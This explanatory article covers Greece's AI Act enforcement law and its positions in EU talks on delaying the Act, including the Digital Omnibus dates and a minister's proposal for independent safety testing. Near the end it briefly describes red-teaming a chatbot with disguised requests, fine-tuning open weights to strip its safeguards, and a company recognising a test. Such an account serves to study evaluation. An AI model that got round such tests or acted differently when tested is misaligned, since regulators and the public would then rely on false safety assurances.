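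The state has taken on stricter obligations than the Act required, at least on paper. It accepted fines on public bodies and created a register of all their AI systems. Ministries must also answer the HDPA's requests by the deadlines it sets. The HDPA must keep its certification of police systems separate from its supervision of them, which should reduce the risk that it judges its own approvals.

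These rules matter because Papastergiou's ministry enthusiastically uses and promotes AI itself. The ministry must declare systems such as its mAigov assistant, which answers questions on the government's online portal, to a register that it also runs. Pharos, a company under the ministry's supervision, may cooperate with the sandbox and so help the firms whose products the HDPA will later inspect. Daedalus may give Greek developers computing power, but it does not show that their products are safe. The minister's argument therefore depends heavily on the HDPA's independence, because the register does not guarantee outsiders a way to check on the ministry themselves.

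### The law since August 2026

After the transparency duties began to apply on 2 August, the HDPA published a press release describing its new roles and how to send questions. The release announced no investigation and no call for sandbox applications.

The head of the AI secretariat expects the first phase to pass without mass fines, but that depends on the HDPA and the product authorities. The secretariat faces an earlier test on 31 December 2026, the deadline for public bodies to declare the AI systems they were already using before the law took effect. The number of entries will give a first indication of how seriously Greek offices take the law. People outside government will be able to judge this only if the ministry publishes at least that number.

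## Greece in the EU debates on simplifying and delaying the Act

While Greece was preparing its own law, EU governments were rewriting the AI Act and postponing parts of it in the Council of the EU, which amends most EU laws together with the European Parliament. Digital ministers meet there as the Telecommunications Council, and officials negotiate the wording between meetings. Greece reportedly asked for the duties on high-risk AI systems to start later, but it opposed any delay in marking AI-generated content. In December 2026, Papastergiou proposed that the EU use its own supercomputers to check AI companies' safety claims.

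### Adopting the Act, May 2024

On 21 May 2024 the Telecommunications Council unanimously approved the final text of the AI Act. Papastergiou told the meeting that member states should apply the new digital laws consistently, according to tameteora.gr, a Greek news site. He suggested that they share good practice, with guidance from the Commission. He also wanted governments to work with companies to understand the needs of the market.

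A small Greek firm that sells hiring software in Germany and Italy has less work if supervisors in all three countries interpret its duties the same way.

Papastergiou added that Greece had begun to set up structures for enforcing the Digital Services Act and would soon have one for the AI Act too. The Greek parliament passed the necessary law almost 26 months later.

### Poland's idea of a pause, June 2025

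The Act states many of the duties for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, the provider of a hiring program must make it appropriately accurate, but the Act does not explain how to measure accuracy. Technical standards are meant to supply these details, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the matching duties. In 2025 the standards were running late, so companies risked having to comply without them.

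Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, collected suggestions from businesses and others for simplifying digital law. It summarised them for further analysis in a Council of the EU paper, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). One suggestion was to "stop the clock", meaning that the EU would postpone duties if standards or other compliance tools were not available. The EU had already done this for some of its sustainability rules. Thirteen industry associations attended a roundtable that Poland held in April, and the paper lists no consumer or civil rights group among the participants.

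Ministers discussed the paper on 6 June. In Finland's official report on the meeting, *Televiestintäneuvosto 6.6.2025*, Kaivola and Simpura (2025) write that Poland called for a way to postpone rules when standards are late and gave the AI Act as an example. The ministers who spoke supported simplification but did not fully agree on whether to delay the Act.

The Commission did not rule out postponing individual parts of the Act, but it warned that companies needed legal certainty and that talk of delay was not helping. Some had already become less committed to complying. A company that expects a postponement has little reason to spend money on meeting the original deadline.

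Kaivola and Simpura do not name the states that spoke about delay, so Greece's view at that point is unknown. They do report what Greece said about protecting minors online, a subject it had put on the agenda with Cyprus, Denmark, France, Slovenia and Spain. Greece was particularly worried about internet addiction and wanted better age verification and a "digital age of majority", a single age limit for the whole EU.

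Several governments agreed that children needed more protection. The discussion showed that compulsory age checks were sensitive and that states might struggle to agree on a single age. Over lunch, the ministers talked informally about AI and the EU's computing capacity, a subject Papastergiou returned to 18 months later.

### The Commission's proposal

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Its main argument for a delay was that the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready, and that starting on time would make compliance much more expensive. A firm might, for instance, design its tests and documentation and then have to redo them when the standard came out. Greece had contributed to the problem by missing the August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisors.

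The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk duties until it had formally decided that adequate standards, specifications or guidelines were available. The duties would start six months after that decision for the uses in Annex III and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If the decision came late or not at all, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products.

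If the Commission had made this decision on 1 March 2027, the maker of a hiring program would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, and the maker of a medical scanner from 1 March 2028. If the decision had come on 1 October 2027, both waiting periods would have ended after the final deadlines, so the deadlines would have applied instead.

A flexible start date would have given people the Act's protection earlier if the standards arrived early, but firms would have known the date only six or twelve months ahead. Germany, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland preferred fixed dates. Germany also wanted to know how the Commission would judge whether the available tools were adequate, and thought member states should have more say in that decision because their authorities would supervise the high-risk systems. These comments appear in WK 3257/2026, a Council of the EU working document from March 2026.

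Austria preferred to keep the original dates for the duties and postpone only the penalties. Under this approach, authorities could have advised firms and ordered corrections before they could fine anyone. This would have given job applicants some protection from August 2026, though firms would still have had to work without finished standards. Greece would have been badly prepared for this approach, because the HDPA had only just received its powers.

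Papastergiou attended the Telecommunications Council of 5 December 2025, where ministers broadly backed simplification, but there is no record of his position on the Omnibus at that meeting. The ministers' broad support is weak evidence of what Greece wanted, particularly because governments that supported simplification disagreed about the dates.

### What Greece asked for in February 2026

Cyprus chaired the negotiations from January 2026 and circulated a first compromise text at the end of that month. In response, Greece proposed December 2027 as the start date for all high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. The Czech Republic suggested August 2028.

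For hiring, benefits and the other uses in Annex III, the Greek date matched the Commission's latest possible start date. For AI in products, it was only four months after the original date. A Greek manufacturer of AI scanners would have had eight months less to prepare than under the final law.

Agence Europe gives no reason for the Greek request, and at least one claim in its account of the timetable debate is doubtful. It lists Germany and Denmark as supporters of the original timetable, but in their comments about two weeks later, Germany asked for an extra twelve months and Denmark backed the new, later dates. The reporter may have confused support for fixed dates with support for the original dates. The account of the Greek request is specific enough that it is probably accurate, but this report is the only source for it.

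By 18 February Cyprus had replaced the Commission's mechanism with two fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Twenty-one governments sent written comments on this second compromise text. Greece, listed as EL in the EU document, did not ask for a single date, and its only comment concerned a much shorter delay.

Under the compromise text, providers of AI generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 would have six more months, until 2 February 2027, to add machine-readable marks to AI-made content. Greece asked the Council to delete this grace period, as it had in the first round of comments. It argued that transparency duties were among those with the greatest effect on EU citizens "right now", given the AI systems then on the market.

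Austria, Belgium, Poland and Spain also asked for the deletion. Poland called the issue a red line and explained that online platforms, fact-checkers and regulators can use the marks to detect AI-made content, even though people can't see them. As a fallback, it offered to let the duty start on 2 November 2026, with no penalties until February 2027. Germany, by contrast, wanted to give generators made only for industrial use until August 2027 to comply, because the code of practice on marking was late.

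Greece had a good point about timing, because AI image and voice generators were already in wide use and every month of delay meant more unmarked content. But the same argument counts against postponing the high-risk duties, which Greece was apparently willing to delay until December 2027, since programs that rank job applicants or decide on benefits also affect citizens now. A better reason to treat marking differently is that it involves less work, as it is one technical task, while providers of high-risk systems have many duties to prepare for.

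Greece made no written comment on several other points that affected it. Germany, with some support from Ireland, suggested giving states more time to name their authorities, or pausing before the Commission opened infringement procedures. Either change would have helped Greece, which was still late in naming its own. Spain, France and Ireland wanted to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and the final law contains such a ban. The Netherlands, Poland and Estonia were among the governments that had doubts about moving so much supervision to the AI Office. Greek officials may have discussed these points in meetings, so the lack of comments in one document does not prove that they had no view.

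### The dates in the final law

The Council and the Parliament adopted the Omnibus in June 2026. It kept the two fixed dates for high-risk systems and shortened the grace period for marking:

| Duty | Original start | Greek request | Final start |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
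| Marks from generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | No delay | 2 December 2026 |

Greece got the date it wanted for Annex III, a longer delay than it wanted for products, and part of what it asked for on marking. Until 2 December 2026, providers of older image generators could lawfully leave out the marks, so the new Greek offence of removing marks could not apply to images made without them.

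Finland warned in February that companies and public bodies needed to know the dates well before August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have started. By then, careful firms had probably paid for much of their preparation, an expense that firms gambling on a delay had avoided.

The postponement also lets more systems stay exempt after the Act's high-risk rules start to apply, because companies have 16 more months to bring them to market. The rules generally apply to a high-risk system that was already on the market only after its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without meeting those rules.

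Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A Greek municipality that buys benefits software in 2026 may therefore be able to use it for almost four years before the high-risk duties apply. Spain wanted the 2030 deadline to cover private users' systems as well, but those systems stayed exempt.

### Checking companies' claims, December 2026

The Telecommunications Council met again on 1 December 2026, chaired by Ireland. In a debate on the safety and resilience of AI, Papastergiou argued that Europe would make full use of AI only if citizens believed that governments could control it. Δούνης reports that he told the other ministers that governments cannot let technology companies decide how much risk societies can bear. In July he had defended the Greek law as "innovation with regulation", but in Brussels he put more weight on regulation.

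Papastergiou's most concrete proposal was to use the computing power of the EU's AI Factories to support the AI Office, so that Europe could examine the safeguards in AI systems and verify companies' assurances independently. AI Factories are centres built around publicly funded supercomputers, where start-ups and researchers can get computing time and technical help to develop AI. Greece has one, called Pharos.

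Suppose a company claims that its chatbot refuses to help anyone make a weapon. The AI Office could write thousands of requests that disguise their purpose, send them to the chatbot and use another AI model to sort the answers. If the company has published the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, the office could also run the model on a public supercomputer and test whether a little extra training removes the safeguards.

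Closed models are harder to check. The office could send its requests over the internet, but the model would still run on the company's machines, and the company might recognise the test. If the company handed over the weights instead, the supercomputing centre would need very good protection against theft. Extra computing power would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The AI Act already lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a provider that refuses. The AI Office may therefore need capacity more than new powers. In February, Poland insisted that the office must have enough technical resources and staff for its larger role, according to the European Union document. Papastergiou's proposal would help with hardware, but the office would still have to find people who can design the tests and interpret the results.

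As Δούνης describes it, the proposal does not specify how much computing time the AI Office would get, who would pay for it, or who would have priority if a start-up had booked the same machines. It is also unclear which models the office would test, and whether it would test them before or after their release. Papastergiou reportedly did not explain what should happen when a test contradicts a company's claim, or whether the public would see the result.

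AI Factories could also face a conflict of interest, because they exist to help developers and a centre might help test a model that its own staff had helped to build. Spain raised a similar worry in February about the Commission, which would both certify and supervise some AI systems. Separate teams for support and testing would reduce the risk.

Papastergiou also called for effective application of the AI Act and a coherent European rulebook without one-sided burdens on European innovation. He probably meant rules that cost European firms more than their foreign competitors, but Δούνης reports no example. The Act applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU, so an American provider has the same duties in Greece as a Greek one. Compliance can still be a heavier burden for small companies, because a large company spreads the cost over far more customers. Tests by the AI Office,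 at least, would fall mostly on the providers of the most powerful models, and nearly all of those providers are based outside Europe.

At the same meeting, Papastergiou supported a French and Spanish initiative on the safety of minors, which Denmark also backed. He was especially concerned about AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. He warned that the risks now extend beyond harmful content to emotional dependence, damage to children's mental wellbeing and effects on how they form relationships. He argued that providers should build in protection from the design stage and be clearly responsible for finding, assessing and limiting these risks.

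The AI Act does fairly little about a typical AI companion. Its requirement to tell users they are talking to a machine does not stop a child from becoming dependent on it. The Act also bans AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, but this could be hard to prove for a companion. Papastergiou saw the EU Kids Act, then under negotiation, as an opportunity to add targeted rules.

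He also repeated Greece's proposal for a European digital age of majority and pointed to its two age-verification tools, Kids Wallet and Gov.gr Wallet. If the limit were 15, such a tool could keep a ten-year-old away from an AI companion, but a 16-year-old could still use the companion and would depend on the provider having designed it safely.
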